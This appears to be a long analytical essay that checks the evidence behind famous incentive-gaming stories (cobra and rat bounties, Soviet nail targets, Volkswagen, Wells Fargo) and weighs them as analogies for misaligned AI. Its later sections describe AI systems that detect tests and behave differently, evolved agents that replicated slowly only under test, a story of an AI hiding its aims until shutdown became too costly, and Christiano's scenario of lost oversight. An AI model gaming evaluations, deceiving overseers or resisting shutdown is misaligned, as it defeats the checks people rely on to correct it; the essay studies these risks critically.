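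The evidence that anyone bred cobras is very poor. Newspapers reported it as an allegation or an insinuation, Bombay officials predicted that people would do it, and the naturalists they eventually consulted thought it improbable. The nearest thing to a documented practice is hatching eggs found in the wild.

These documents do not support the claim about released snakes. None of the passages that the Friends of Snakes Society quotes mentions a release, even as a rumour. The story's ending also depends on the government cancelling its bounty on cobras, but Madras reduced the bounty and kept paying it.

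The Friends of Snakes Society goes further and concludes that the breeding "almost certainly never happened". Its report deserves serious attention because it gives dates and archive references that a historian could check, and the British Library independently describes Nicholson's trial from the India Office Records. But the group campaigns for snakes and wants economists to stop using a term that it regards as a racist fable, and some of its arguments are weak. For example, it takes the absence of similar rumours about tigers and wolves as a sign that the cobra rumour came from the colonial imagination. A simpler explanation is that hardly anyone could have bred tigers in secret.

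The group's main evidence is that it found no contemporary documentation of cobra breeding and no record of a prosecution. How much this proves depends on how likely breeding was to leave a record. A family that kept a few snakes might easily have escaped notice, but a trade large enough to fill a city with cobras probably would not have, especially when officials were already suspicious and looking for reasons not to pay more. The lack of records is therefore strong evidence against the full story but only weak evidence against occasional breeding, so it is safer to say that breeding is unproven than that it never happened.

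### The rat bounty in Hanoi

The Hanoi story has a much better source. Michael Vann, an American historian, came across it by chance in 1995 while researching the city's colonial history in the French archives at Aix-en-Provence. He told Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, that he used to entertain himself by calling up files with strange or funny titles, and that one was called "Destruction of Animals in the City". He lists his article about it, "Of Rats, Rice, and Race", under May 2003 in *Michael G. Vann's Publications*. He later turned the article into an illustrated book, Vann and Clarke, whose contents page lists a section of primary sources.

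Vann told Franceschini that the idea of a perverse incentive was new to him when the producers of Freakonomics called him in 2012 about his research. This makes the story more credible, because the economic moral did not shape his original account.

Plague had spread from southern China, and French scientists had recently helped to show that rat fleas carried the disease. Rats thrived in Hanoi's new sewers, and some climbed up the pipes into the toilets of French houses. The city sent workers into the sewers to kill the rats, but the workers went on strike. In 1902 officials offered the public a bounty on rats.

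The sources differ slightly on the terms. Vann told Franceschini that officials paid "a few cents" for each tail brought to a police station. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) gives the price as one cent, citing Vann's article for the episode. It treats Hanoi as one instance of a very general kind of failure. In its account, officials first paid professional rat catchers for whole corpses, then switched to tails when the heaps of corpses became a nuisance. If that is right, the officials created the loophole themselves for convenience, because people could cut off a rat's tail without killing the rat.

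The daily counts are the best documented part of the story. Vann's file contained about a hundred identical forms, dated from April to July 1902, that listed the rats killed in two districts of the city. The counts began at a few hundred a day and soon reached the thousands, often between 7,000 and 14,000. Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* gives a peak of 20,112 on 21 June. The counts then fell to a few hundred, then to a few dozen, and finally to zero.

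These forms are good evidence of what officials recorded, but they don't show that anyone gamed the bounty. Vann told Franceschini that the file contained no explanation of the figures, and several would fit. For example, the hunters may have run out of easy rats to catch, or the city may have stopped paying. It is also unclear how many of the rats were dead, since the total could include live ones if clerks recorded tails as kills.

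Vann's evidence for the gaming came from other sources, in research that took him to archives in Aix, Paris and Hanoi. He told Franceschini that after three months officials discovered that people were farming rats, cutting off their tails and releasing them to breed. Officials also found a network smuggling rats and other rodents into the city from all over Tonkin, the surrounding region of northern Vietnam. Nicholson had predicted almost exactly this for cobras in Bangalore.

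The tailless rats are the most convincing part of this account. People could see them, and the city's bounty on tails seems the likeliest explanation. The rat catchers' motive is less certain. Vann says the catchers released the rats to breed more, while John and colleagues write only that the animals were "perhaps" left alive for this purpose. The more cautious wording seems right, because a missing tail doesn't show why the rat was left alive. A hunter who already had the tail may have seen no reason to kill the animal.

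The evidence for the rat farms comes from officials' reports. Now I Know's *The Worst Way to Calm the Rat Population?* quotes an account by Atlas Obscura, a travel and history website, in which health inspectors discovered the farms in the countryside outside Hanoi. The same account attributes the smuggling only to "reports". Saigoneer warns that the records are disorganised and incomplete, leaving the details "fuzzy".

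If colonial prejudice is a reason to dismiss the cobra rumour, it may well be a reason to doubt the French inspectors too, who were also explaining the failure of their own scheme. But the inspectors are supposed to have found farms, whereas the officials in Bombay only expected them. Rats also breed readily in captivity, so Phipson's practical objection to the cobra story does not apply.

John and colleagues add an ending in which the city stopped the programme, people released their worthless rats and the rat population surged, as in the cobra story. The summary that Vann gave Franceschini includes neither a mass release nor a surge. In his version, people cut off rats' tails and released the animals throughout the scheme, and the authorities eventually decided that harsher measures worked better, such as quarantining the sick and burning their belongings. A surge would also be hard to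 establish, because the surviving counts are of rats killed, not live rats.

### Whether the tail was the problem

In a commentary published with John and colleagues' article, the social psychologist Fernández-Dols objected to its use of Hanoi. He read Vann as showing that the count of dead rats was one of many exploitative practices through which the French were trying to build an ideal new France in Asia, rather than a faulty proxy. They had put French sewers into a tropical city, where rats flourished in them, and then sent Vietnamese workers into the filth to kill the rats. In his view, the scheme failed because the goal was impossible, and a better measure would not have saved it.

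Fernández-Dols also thought it more plausible that the rat catchers had found a way to keep everyone happy under impossible rules than that they were acting out of amoral self-interest. In support, he cited an experiment in which he and his colleagues asked people to report the outcome of a coin toss that could earn them money. Participants cheated when the instructions seemed arbitrarily imposed, but not when the rules were clear and the procedure was fair.

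John and colleagues replied in the same issue. They accepted that many goals are ill-conceived and worth abandoning, citing his example of recreating France in Vietnam, but thought he went "decidedly too far" in blaming goals rather than proxies in general. If a goal is worth having, they argued, people can still work to make its measure more accurate and more legitimate. In answer to several commentators, they added that whether a proxy has failed always depends on whose goal one has in mind.

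That broader point answers part of the objection. The officials wanted fewer rats as well as a French city. Even if building the city was hopeless, counting severed tails was a bad way to measure progress in reducing the number of rats, and it would have been just as bad in a town with a legitimate government.

Fernández-Dols has the stronger case on motives, and Vann's view is close to his. In Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, Vann calls the episode "a story of the supposedly powerless outsmarting the powerful". If people gamed the bounty partly because they resented the government that offered it, Hanoi is a poor guide to how people respond to targets they consider fair. Generalising from colonial bounties to ordinary workplaces would be especially risky.

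### What the two stories can support

The cobra story still works as an illustration if the writer calls it a legend. It shows the difference between a proxy and a goal clearly, because everyone understands that a pile of dead cobras is not the same as a safe city. The Hanoi rat story does this equally well, and a historian's research supports it, so writers have little reason to prefer the cobra story.

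Nobody has documented the cobra story, so it can't be used to prove that people game bounties. Hanoi's rat bounty can, because the tailless rats are good evidence that people collected it without doing what the city was paying for. The rat farms probably existed too, but the evidence for them is weaker. Neither the cobra story nor the Hanoi case is documented well enough to prove that a bounty can leave a city with more pests than it had before.

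Neither story gives a base rate for gamed bounties, and the Indian records are some evidence against a high one. Several provinces ran snake bounties, and Madras alone paid for more than a million snakes in a year, yet nobody has documented the breeding that officials feared. A proper count of bounty schemes would list each province separately, with no proven case of breeding, but popular retellings have turned them into a single spectacular failure in Delhi. The lack of proven breeding doesn't show that the bounties worked, and Nicholson doubted that any reward could reduce the number of cobras. Hanoi is a single case, found because a bored historian was requesting odd-sounding files.

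The cobra farms are too poorly documented to use as a model of how incentives fail. Cancelling a bad incentive may sometimes make things worse, but the story of the released snakes isn't evidence of that.

The Hanoi case is more useful, within limits. The evidence for the severed tails is strong enough to support the comparison with the library robot's double scans, though training can produce such behavior without any grievance against the people who set the reward. The evidence for the farms and the smuggling is weaker, and like other schemes that require planning, they are a reasonable model only for AI systems that can also plan.

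## Soviet output targets: the nail joke and the documented distortions

The Soviet Union set output targets for factories and farms nationwide for decades, and managers' pay and careers depended on them. This system provides many more cases than Hanoi's rat bounty, which covered one city for a few months. The nail factory story, though popular with writers on AI risk, is among the worst documented.

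### How a plan target worked

*Forging Success* (Harrison 2010), a study of cheating by Soviet managers, describes how targets were passed down to factories. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, set priorities. Planners turned these into production quotas for ministries and regions, and ministries and local authorities divided the quotas among factories, farms and offices. In industry, construction and transport, a quota was usually a sum in roubles, with each product valued at a fixed plan price. For food and timber, it was a weight or a volume.

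Managers wanted income, promotion and a quiet life, among other things, but nearly all of these aims depended on fulfilling the plan. A factory director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary, and in some cases far more. Harrison takes these figures from Joseph Berliner, an American economist whose 1957 book drew on Soviet managers and officials who had emigrated. A director with a basic salary of 1,000 roubles a month and a 30 per cent bonus would earn 1,300 roubles for fulfilling the plan but only 1,000 for reaching 99 per cent of it.

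Going far beyond the plan was less attractive, even though the state rewarded it, because planners might raise the quota the following year. *Forging Success* (Harrison 2009), an earlier version of the study, gives the figures that managers claimed in 16 cases of false reporting. The median claim was 100.9 per cent of the plan, only slightly more than the managers needed.

### The giant nail

The picture behind the story comes from *Krokodil* ("Crocodile"), a Soviet satirical magazine. It shows one enormous nail hanging from a crane. A worker asks who needs such a nail, and the boss replies that this doesn't matter and the main thing is that they have fulfilled the nail plan in one go.

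Some people date the cartoon to 1954 and others to about 1960. The earlier date is more credible because it comes with a specific citation, to page 5 of issue number 5. *Krokodil* appeared three times a month. A library's catalogue entry for Pravda's *Crocodile* (1953) dates number 31 of that year to 10 November, which fits that schedule, so number 5 of 1954 would have come out around 20 February.

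The catalogue entry also gives a print run of 350,000 copies and names the publisher as *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper. The party was therefore willing to print the joke, and presumably expected readers to recognise it. But the artist may have exaggerated a real factory's output or made up the whole thing, and the caption doesn't identify a particular place.

The cartoon also lacks two parts of the story people now tell, the tiny nails and the planners' switch from counting nails to weighing them. Both appear in a 1957 *Newsweek* item about a nail factory in Kuibyshev, now Samara. The manager exceeded his quota by making only small nails. When the Construction Trust reported a shortage of large nails, the authorities changed the quota from number to weight, and he then made only large ones. He never made medium nails because they didn't help him meet his quota.

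*Newsweek*'s account names a city and a customer but no manager, year or informant, and nobody seems to have traced its source. A Western reporter would have had trouble checking it on the spot. In March, U.S. News & World Report (1957) published an account by an American visitor who complained that visits had become increasingly difficult to arrange after the first wave of tourists. *Newsweek* may have relied on a Soviet newspaper, an emigrant or a joke that was already circulating three years after the cartoon.

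The nails in the item are more believable than those in the cartoon. The manager made ordinary nails in the wrong sizes, which somebody could at least have used, and a shortage of large nails is an ordinary complaint for builders. But the plot is suspiciously neat, because one foolish target is immediately followed by its opposite.

In 1964, Time's *Russia*, a long article on the Soviet Union, presented both halves of the nail factory story as hypotheticals and did not mention Kuibyshev. It added its own punchline, that a target in roubles would give the country its first "Solid Gold Nail Factory". Later retellings again present the factory as real, and descriptions of the cartoon have changed too. The American economist Paul Craig Roberts describes two cranes and a manager receiving the Order of Lenin.

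### What each target rewards

The joke's logic can be checked with invented numbers, whether or not the factory existed. Suppose a factory has 1,000 kilograms of steel and can make small nails of 2 grams, medium nails of 10 grams and large nails of 50 grams, with no waste. The plan prices are 1 rouble per kilogram for small nails, 1.50 for medium and 1.20 for large. Builders need 100,000 small nails, 50,000 medium and 6,000 large, which would use all the steel.

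| How the factory uses the steel | Number of nails | Weight | Value at plan prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| All small | 500,000 | 1,000 kg | 1,000 roubles |
| All medium | 100,000 | 1,000 kg | 1,500 roubles |
| All large | 20,000 | 1,000 kg | 1,200 roubles |
| The mix that builders need | 156,000 | 1,000 kg | 1,310 roubles |

Managers who want the highest count make only small nails, as in the story. If they want the highest value instead, they make only medium nails, the size that the Kuibyshev manager supposedly ignored. They choose this size regardless of demand because the planners gave it the highest price per kilogram, and a different price list would lead them to overproduce a different size.

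A fixed stock of steel weighs the same whatever the factory makes from it, so a weight target alone doesn't favor large nails as the joke suggests. Every mix of nails earns the same score, including the one builders need. Large nails become attractive only if something besides steel is scarce. If each nail takes one machine stroke, for example, the factory can meet a weight target with 20,000 strokes by making large nails, but needs 156,000 to make the mix builders need. A manager short of machine time or workers would then choose large nails and, in the extreme case, make the cartoon's single giant nail.

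The size of the quota matters as much as its unit. With a quota of 150,000 nails, the builders' mix meets the target and the manager has no need to distort production. With a quota of 300,000, the factory could still make all 6,000 large nails if it cut medium nails from 50,000 to 14,000 and made 280,000 small ones. Only a quota of 500,000 requires it to make nothing but small nails. Soviet managers generally aimed to meet the plan without going far past it, so we would expect partial distortions of this kind, and a factory devoted to one absurd product would be unusual. An algorithm that keeps pushing a score upward has no quota at which to stop, so in that respect the cartoon may resemble machine learning more closely than it resembles Soviet industry.

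### Chandeliers, sheet steel and lorries

The documented complaints are less extreme than the nail joke. Alec Nove, a British economist who specialised in the Soviet Union, collected several in *An Economic History of the USSR* (1969). Mills made steel sheet too heavy because their targets were set in tons, and accepting orders for thin sheet put those targets at risk. In a later book he added that sheet glass was too heavy and paper too thick for the same reason.

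The steel case works the same way as the large nails. A ton of sheet 2 millimetres thick covers half the area of a ton at 1 millimetre, so customers who needed thin sheet got less use out of each ton, while the mill got the same credit for less rolling. The thick sheet still had value, but it was a poorer use of the steel, and the tonnage figures could not show this.

Nove also reported that lorries made useless journeys to fulfil plans set in ton-kilometres. Moving one ton of goods one kilometre counts as one ton-kilometre. If a lorry carries five tons of sand for 100 kilometres and then brings the same sand back, its total of 1,000 ton-kilometres is accurate, but it has delivered nothing. This closely resembles the invented library robot that scanned the same novel all day.

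Nikita Khrushchev, then the Soviet leader, gave two more examples, which Nove cites from *Pravda* of 2 July 1959. Factories made chandeliers too heavy because their plans were in tons, and sofas too large because that was the easiest way to fulfil a plan in roubles. The sofa example shows that planners could not have solved the problem by measuring value.

Khrushchev is a fairly good witness because he was describing an embarrassing failure of an economy he ran. But he may have been repeating a joke, and he had an interest in blaming managers for shortages. Nove was careful to call his examples "semi-anecdotal". In the passage on steel and lorries, he does not identify a mill or say how much sheet came out too thick. The examples are good evidence that informed people inside and outside the country thought the problem was real. They don't show how large it was or whether such distortions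 were typical of the Soviet economy.

Michael Ellman's *Planning Problems in the USSR* describes a more specific case, a chemical equipment factory in Tambov that avoided switching to better models because they were lighter and its plan was measured in weight. The target did harm by discouraging an improvement, without producing anything visibly absurd.

Time reported that employees at the Moscow Cable Factory cut its copper consumption by 260 tons, but the plan for 1963 also required the factory to supply waste metal to other plants. The factory could not meet this quota without manufacturing scrap, so it fell 590 tons short and had to pay a fine equivalent to $102,000. If the account is accurate, the factory lost money because it did not game its target. The case fits Kerr's complaint about rewarding one thing while hoping for another better than it fits Goodhart's law.

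### Tiny shoes

The shoe factory story on the Alignment Forum's page may be a garbled version of one in *Social Problems in a Free Society*. In that book, the sociologist Myles Kelleher writes that a Soviet shoe factory made 100,000 pairs for young boys instead of men's shoes in a range of sizes. Small shoes took less leather, so the factory could make more pairs from its allotment and earn a bonus. This has the same structure as the count target for nails, with leather in place of steel. Kelleher's factory supplied the wrong customers, but its shoes were not "useless", as they are in the Alignment Forum's version, because boys could wear them.

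Another possible source is Meyer Kron's memoirs, in which he recalls a Russian factory that labelled cut, unassembled leather as complete shoes. Those shoes were useless, but the factory got its numbers by fraud, not by gaming its target as Kelleher's factory did.

### False reports of plan fulfilment

Fraud like Kron's was common enough for Soviet officials to have a word for it. *Pripiski*, or "add-ons", were fictional goods that a manager included in the report of plan fulfilment. Harrison studies these, which he writes "generally involved unambiguous lies", and distinguishes them from cases in which managers lowered quality in ways that nobody could verify. His figures therefore cannot be used to count cases like the nail manager or the makers of heavy chandeliers.

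Before the Soviet archives opened, researchers relied mostly on censored newspapers and on emigrants. Berliner's informants told him that managers rarely risked "taking a figure out of the air", which was a great crime, but frequently "prolonged the day" by counting the next period's output towards the current plan. Later interview studies also concluded that small lies were widespread and that large ones were dangerous. However, Harrison points out that the authorities let only low-level staff emigrate, and that many of them knew of such events at second hand.

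Harrison used copies of court and party files in the Hoover Archive at Stanford. One set consists of summaries of 59 court cases from a crackdown that followed a secret decree of July 1946. The other contains 101 investigations between 1943 and 1962 by the party control commission, which dealt with misconduct by party members. The investigators considered the allegations proven in 88 of them.

Court summaries seldom describe how managers falsified their reports, but the party files often do. In 22 of the 88 proven cases, managers reported unfinished work as finished. On 31 August 1943 the director of a tank factory told Moscow that he had fulfilled the August plan, but he did not complete it until 15 September. That left him behind on the September plan too, so he repeated the lie on 2 October. His minister awarded the factory third prize in a national competition. The factory then reported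 no output for two weeks while it made the tanks it had already claimed.

In 12 cases, farms obtained receipts for produce they had not delivered. In 1960 officials in one Ukrainian district gave farms receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes and paid them 340 roubles a ton, on condition that the farms deliver in spring or pay back 700 roubles a ton. By spring the farms had consumed the potatoes, so they paid the penalty. They lost 720,000 roubles overall, but the plan was met on paper.

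Another 12 cases involved inferior goods. In the last days of 1960, city leaders in Cheliabinsk signed a false statement that 36 apartment blocks were complete. The blocks lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and some had no roof. This was false reporting, though the buildings could easily feature in a story about a gamed housing target.

Fraud and gaming are hardest to tell apart in the 13 cases of double counting. In 1958 officials in a district north of Moscow expected to miss their target for dairy products, so they had 12 farm managers pool their cash and send agents to buy some from shops and warehouses in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The farms then sold these products to the state. They obtained about a ton and a half this way, towards a plan of 38.4 tons. Smugglers who brought rats into Hanoi from the countryside were doing much the same thing. The farms were gaming the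 target if it counted any products they delivered, but lying if it counted only products they had made. Harrison treats the scheme as false accounting, which seems right because the plan was meant to record new production.

The lies in the files are large. Harrison gives a median of 22 per cent of the plan in the ten court cases that include a figure and 16 per cent in 29 party cases. But the files contain only the cases that somebody noticed, reported and thought worth pursuing, so these medians do not indicate the size of a typical Soviet lie. Only five of the 39 cases involved less than 4 per cent of the plan, and Harrison infers that far more small lies went undetected or were ignored.

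In the first four months of the crackdown, courts convicted 242 of the 249 people tried and sentenced four to death. The party control commission was much more lenient, and most of its cases ended in a reprimand or a demotion. Harrison suggests that after Stalin a false report could suit the leadership when a plan was impossible, because it saved the leaders from admitting their mistake and the workers from the strain of attempting the plan.

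He also offers a simple model of the manager's choice. Producing more gets harder as real output rises, and lying gets harder as the lie grows, so the manager does some of each, up to the point where their marginal costs are equal. Suppose the marginal cost of real output *x* is *x* and the marginal cost of fictional output *λ* is 3*λ*. Under a plan of 100 units, the manager produces 75 and invents 25. If the planners raise the plan to 120, the manager produces 90 and invents 30. A higher target brings more lying but also more goods, so in this model the target still does some good as it becomes less trustworthy. The model leaves out any harm managers might do in reaching for the extra output.

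Meat production in Riazan, a province southeast of Moscow, shows what that harm could look like. Harrison summarises the affair from work by the historian Oleg Khlevniuk. In December 1958 Khrushchev launched a campaign to match the United States in meat consumption per person by 1965, which required raising deliveries from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Riazan's party leader, Aleksei Larionov, made ambitious promises, and other regions followed. Reported deliveries soared. Provinces passed some of the meat between them and counted it more than once, and some existed only as a promise of future deliveries. But much of it was real, from farms that had slaughtered huge numbers of animals, including horses. The scandal broke in January 1961, and Larionov shot himself.

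The slaughter, which was a form of gaming, matters most for the argument about AI. The double counting was closer to fraud. An animal killed to meet this year's target produces no milk or young next year, so a campaign to increase the Soviet meat supply depleted the herds it depended on.

### Citing the nails

AISafety.info and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* are right to call the nail factory possibly fictional and apocryphal. The best-known version of the story is satire, and the only report that names a factory has no known source. But the problem it mocks is well documented. A writer who only wants to explain what a proxy is can still use the giant nail as an example and credit *Krokodil*.

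A writer who wants to show that Soviet targets distorted production should use Nove's steel sheet or Khrushchev's sofas instead of the nail joke, and keep Nove's word "semi-anecdotal". Riazan better supports the claim that chasing a measure can damage the goal behind it. The tank factory fits a different argument, about systems that deceive the people who evaluate them, and is comparable only to an AI system that can misreport its own results. Writers probably keep returning to the joke because one huge nail on a crane is simpler than any of these cases.

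## Corporate fraud and profit-seeking firms as models of misaligned AI

Corporate scandals are much better documented than the stories about Soviet nails or Indian cobras, because regulators investigated them while the records still existed and the companies admitted much of what they had done. Writers on AI risk mostly cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars could detect emissions tests. Some writers go further and treat the firm itself as a badly aligned optimiser, because it pursues profit, which is only a proxy for the value it gives its customers.

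### Volkswagen's emissions software

American law limits how much nitrogen oxide a diesel car may emit. Regulators measure these emissions in a laboratory, with the car running on rollers, and use the result as a proxy for what the car emits on the road.

Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during testing. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

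A West Virginia University study exposed the difference by taking measurements on the road, according to Ferrara's *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026). The International Council on Clean Transportation had commissioned the study. The EPA and its Californian counterpart then demanded an explanation. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

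The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September for about 482,000 cars sold since 2008, as Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reported. A second notice in November covered larger engines, which emitted up to nine times the limit. The total eventually reached about 590,000 cars.

There is little doubt about the facts of the Volkswagen case. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. A notice of violation contains only allegations, and *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the earlier announcement from the California regulator CARB, referred to Volkswagen's "alleged actions".

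Volkswagen both gamed the test and committed fraud. It gamed the test with software that made the cars run cleanly on the laboratory rollers but not on the road, so the readings were accurate. It committed fraud by selling the cars as compliant with the Clean Air Act, which bans such software. The case is useful for thinking about AI because nobody had to falsify a reading, which writers miss when they say that the company faked its results.

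### Volkswagen as a model for AI that detects tests

Hendrycks and colleagues write that, in this case, the US government believed it was rewarding lower emissions but was really rewarding cars for passing a test. The facts fully support this.

They then compare Volkswagen to an AI that behaves well under observation and later takes a "treacherous turn". In an accompanying short story, a company retrains its system until it passes every safety test. The system is helpful for a long time after release because it understands that people would otherwise shut it down, and it turns on them only once shutting it down has become too costly.

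The Volkswagen case is a good model for an AI that behaves differently when it detects a test, but it offers no precedent for one that behaves well in ordinary use until it can get away with something worse. Volkswagen's cars polluted from their first day on the road, so anyone who measured their exhaust there could detect the cheating. Monitoring ordinary use would not expose an AI that was still waiting for its opportunity.

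The comparison is also limited because Volkswagen's engineers understood the test. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, weakens that objection by discussing Volkswagen alongside an experiment with evolving AI agents. The researchers ran a safety test meant to eliminate variants that replicated quickly. Instead, the agents evolved to replicate slowly only during the test. Selection alone can explain this, without any agent knowing what a test was, because variants that happened to slow down under test conditions survived and left descendants.

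*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) is more cautious. It describes the Volkswagen diesel scandal as representative of cases in which software defeated a test but the impulse to deceive came from people. It also cites smartphones that boost their performance when running common benchmarks. In August 2025 it reported no known case in which the impulse had come from an AI and the failed test had led to significant harm. By this account, the Volkswagen scandal is evidence of what companies do with software, but only suggestive of what software might learn to do without them.

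Ferrara tries to cover both possibilities with a single definition. In emissions law, a defeat device is a component that detects a test and changes the engine's behavior to get a better result. Ferrara's version for AI has three conditions. Some property of the input, π, must be more or less common in testing than in real use. The system must behave differently when π is present, without anyone having declared this. And the system, M, must do better in testing than in use on the test's stated criterion, φ:

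E_eval[φ(M)] − E_deploy[φ(M)] ≥ Δ > 0

The two terms are the system's average scores in testing and in use, and Δ is the size of the gap. For Volkswagen, π would be the pattern of steering and timing typical of a car on rollers, and φ would be compliance with the limit. Intent isn't part of the definition, so it applies equally to "engineered" devices, which somebody installed, and "emergent" ones, which arise during training. Ferrara argues that some current AI systems contain emergent devices.

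The definition seems too loose to support that argument. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 90 per cent of short questions and 60 per cent of long ones. It scores 84 per cent on a test in which 80 per cent of the questions are short. If only 30 per cent of users' questions are short, it answers 69 per cent of all their questions correctly. Question length meets all three conditions, yet the chatbot just had an easier test. Ferrara tries to exclude such accidents by saying that no property of the input causes the change, but question length does cause it here. Volkswagen's switch differs because engineers put it there to beat the test. For a trained system, the equivalent evidence would be that training favoured the switch because it raised test scores.

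Ferrara's first AI example dates from April 2025, when Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LMArena, a leaderboard based on head-to-head comparisons of language models. That version briefly ranked second, but Meta released a different one to the public. LMArena said that Meta's reading of the submission policy had not matched LMArena's expectations, and it revised the policy. The example doesn't involve emergent behavior. As at Volkswagen, people arranged for the test to measure something other than what customers would get.

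Ferrara also defends the term "defeat device" for its effect on readers. The term suggests a legal violation, and regulators, judges and science journalists already know the Volkswagen case. Ferrara is unusually candid about using a story to persuade. But the suggestion of wrongdoing fits Volkswagen better than it fits a developer whose system picked up the behavior in training without anyone noticing.

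Researchers have also used the comparison to represent pessimism about AI. The "doomsday packet" in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes a condensed version of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, and this version keeps the sentence about Volkswagen.

### Wells Fargo's sales targets

Wells Fargo, an American bank, seems to feature much less in writing about AI risk, although its sales scandal illustrates more of that writing's points about proxies. The main source is the statement of facts in the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of February 2020. The bank paid $3 billion and would avoid prosecution if it kept to the terms. It negotiated the agreement, and "Executive A", the senior manager blamed there, was not a party to it. But the bank accepted as true many facts that were very damaging to itself.

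From 1998 the bank increasingly emphasized "cross-selling", or selling additional products to existing customers. It told investors that it sold people only what they needed. As proof of success, it published a cross-sell metric, the average number of accounts and products per household. For example, if 1,000 households had 6,000 products, the metric would be 6.0. If employees opened another 110 accounts for them, it would rise to 6.11, whether or not anyone used the accounts.

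Managers gave branch employees sales goals that rose nearly every year through 2013. By about 2010, people in various parts of the bank thought the goals were far too high to meet by selling products that customers wanted. Many employees believed they would be disciplined or fired if they fell short.

Thousands of employees cheated, and the bank itself called much of what they did "gaming". Some of it was fraud in the sense used here, because employees forged signatures and opened accounts without the customer's knowledge, then counted them as sales although nobody had bought anything. Other employees talked customers into accounts they did not need. This was gaming, because the sales were real but useless. According to the agreement, the unauthorised or fraudulent accounts numbered in the millions, while there were "significant numbers" of unneeded and unwanted ones, for which it gives no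 more precise figure.

The bank's safeguards gave employees more things to game. Employees got credit for a new account only once it held some money, so they moved money into it from the customer's other accounts or deposited their own. Bill-payment accounts counted only after a payment, so employees asked customers to make a token one. Some employees changed customers' phone numbers or email addresses, which could keep the bank's satisfaction surveys from reaching them. An AI developer who patches a reward after each exploit may similarly see the system find ways around the patches.

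Past cheating also increased the pressure to cheat again. When managers set the next year's goals, they rarely allowed for the false and useless accounts in the previous year's total, so employees who had reached a goal by gaming it then had to exceed that result. The Soviet tank director who reported September's tanks as August's had likewise made September's target harder to meet.

Senior managers heard about the problem early. The bank dismissed a group of employees in Colorado for gaming in 2002, and in 2004 an internal investigator called it a "growing plague". In 2015, however, the bank's main federal regulator received information that minimised the problem. The public learned its scale only in September 2016, when the bank settled with several authorities for $185 million in penalties. CFPB (2016), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's summary of its order, reports the bank's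 estimate that employees had opened more than two million deposit and credit card accounts that customers may not have authorised. Between 2011 and 2016 the bank dismissed over 5,300 employees for sales violations, almost all of them from branches.

Executives had their own proxy to protect, the cross-sell metric. It rose by 0.11 in 2013, which the bank presented to investors as a record. Of that, 0.04 came from adding a new type of product to the count. The other 0.07 came from accounts and products that nobody had used for at least a year. Managers later developed a measure that counted only products in use but never published it, partly because they feared questions about past sales practices.

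The Wells Fargo case clearly shows that employees can game a measure inside a firm, and that managers can defend a bad measure once their reputation depends on it. It is weaker evidence of how often sales targets fail. Employees largely missed even the goals that the bank had lowered partway through the year, so the pressure did not make everyone cheat enough to reach them. The case is also not a simple example of a firm maximising profit, because many of the accounts were worth little or nothing to the bank, and its shares lost about $7.8 billion in value when the scandal broke.

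### Christiano's forecast

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes how this kind of failure might spread through a whole society. He expects trouble to build up slowly, as machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure, and doubts that a catastrophe will begin with a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise.

His argument starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is far less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because nobody can quickly measure the result. Similarly, a police force can reduce reported crime more easily than it can prevent crime. This part of the argument relies on historical evidence, and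 both the Soviet plan and Wells Fargo support it.

Christiano then argues that machine learning widens the difference. Algorithms can search an enormous number of strategies for raising a score, which adds to institutions' existing tendency to favour what they can count. People now strongly influence where society goes by thinking and talking about the future they want. Christiano expects that influence to shrink relative to that of systems that trial and error has made far more effective. Social media algorithms that hold people's attention with enraging material are an early sign of this score-seeking, but the decline in human influence is a forecast.

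Christiano then applies this to institutions. Companies serve consumers, and profit measures how well they do it. Eventually, he writes, pursuing profit will mostly mean "manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft". Advisers will manipulate investors who try to do good into believing they have succeeded. Police forces will create a false sense of security and suppress complaints, and legislators will find ever more convincing ways to appear to solve problems.

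Firms have done some of these things already. Volkswagen deceived buyers and regulators, and Wells Fargo took fees it had no right to. But Christiano's argument depends on the word "mostly", which the scandals don't support. Volkswagen's customers wanted cars and got them, though the cars were dirtier than promised. Christiano's claim that the economy will come to run mainly on manipulation depends on the effect of machine learning, which no past scandal can show.

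In the last step of Christiano's argument, people lose the ability to correct the system. He accepts that for a while they will notice the failures, improve the proxies and ban the worst abuses. As the system grows more complex, this work will become too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people will automate it, and the automated version will pursue measurable targets of its own. In time, millions of systems with simple goals will work against any large attempt at reform. Countries that slow down will fall behind economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because for a time people really will be getting richer.

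So far, the record of corporate scandals points against Christiano's forecast, though it is not very reassuring. Volkswagen sold cars with the software from the 2009 model year until 2015, and gaming at Wells Fargo lasted for at least 14 years. Both schemes ended because outsiders could check something the company did not control. Researchers could measure exhaust on the road, and customers could say they had never asked for an account. Christiano's forecast requires checks of this kind to stop working. People at these companies tried to disable them by altering phone numbers and misinforming a regulator, but succeeded only for a time.

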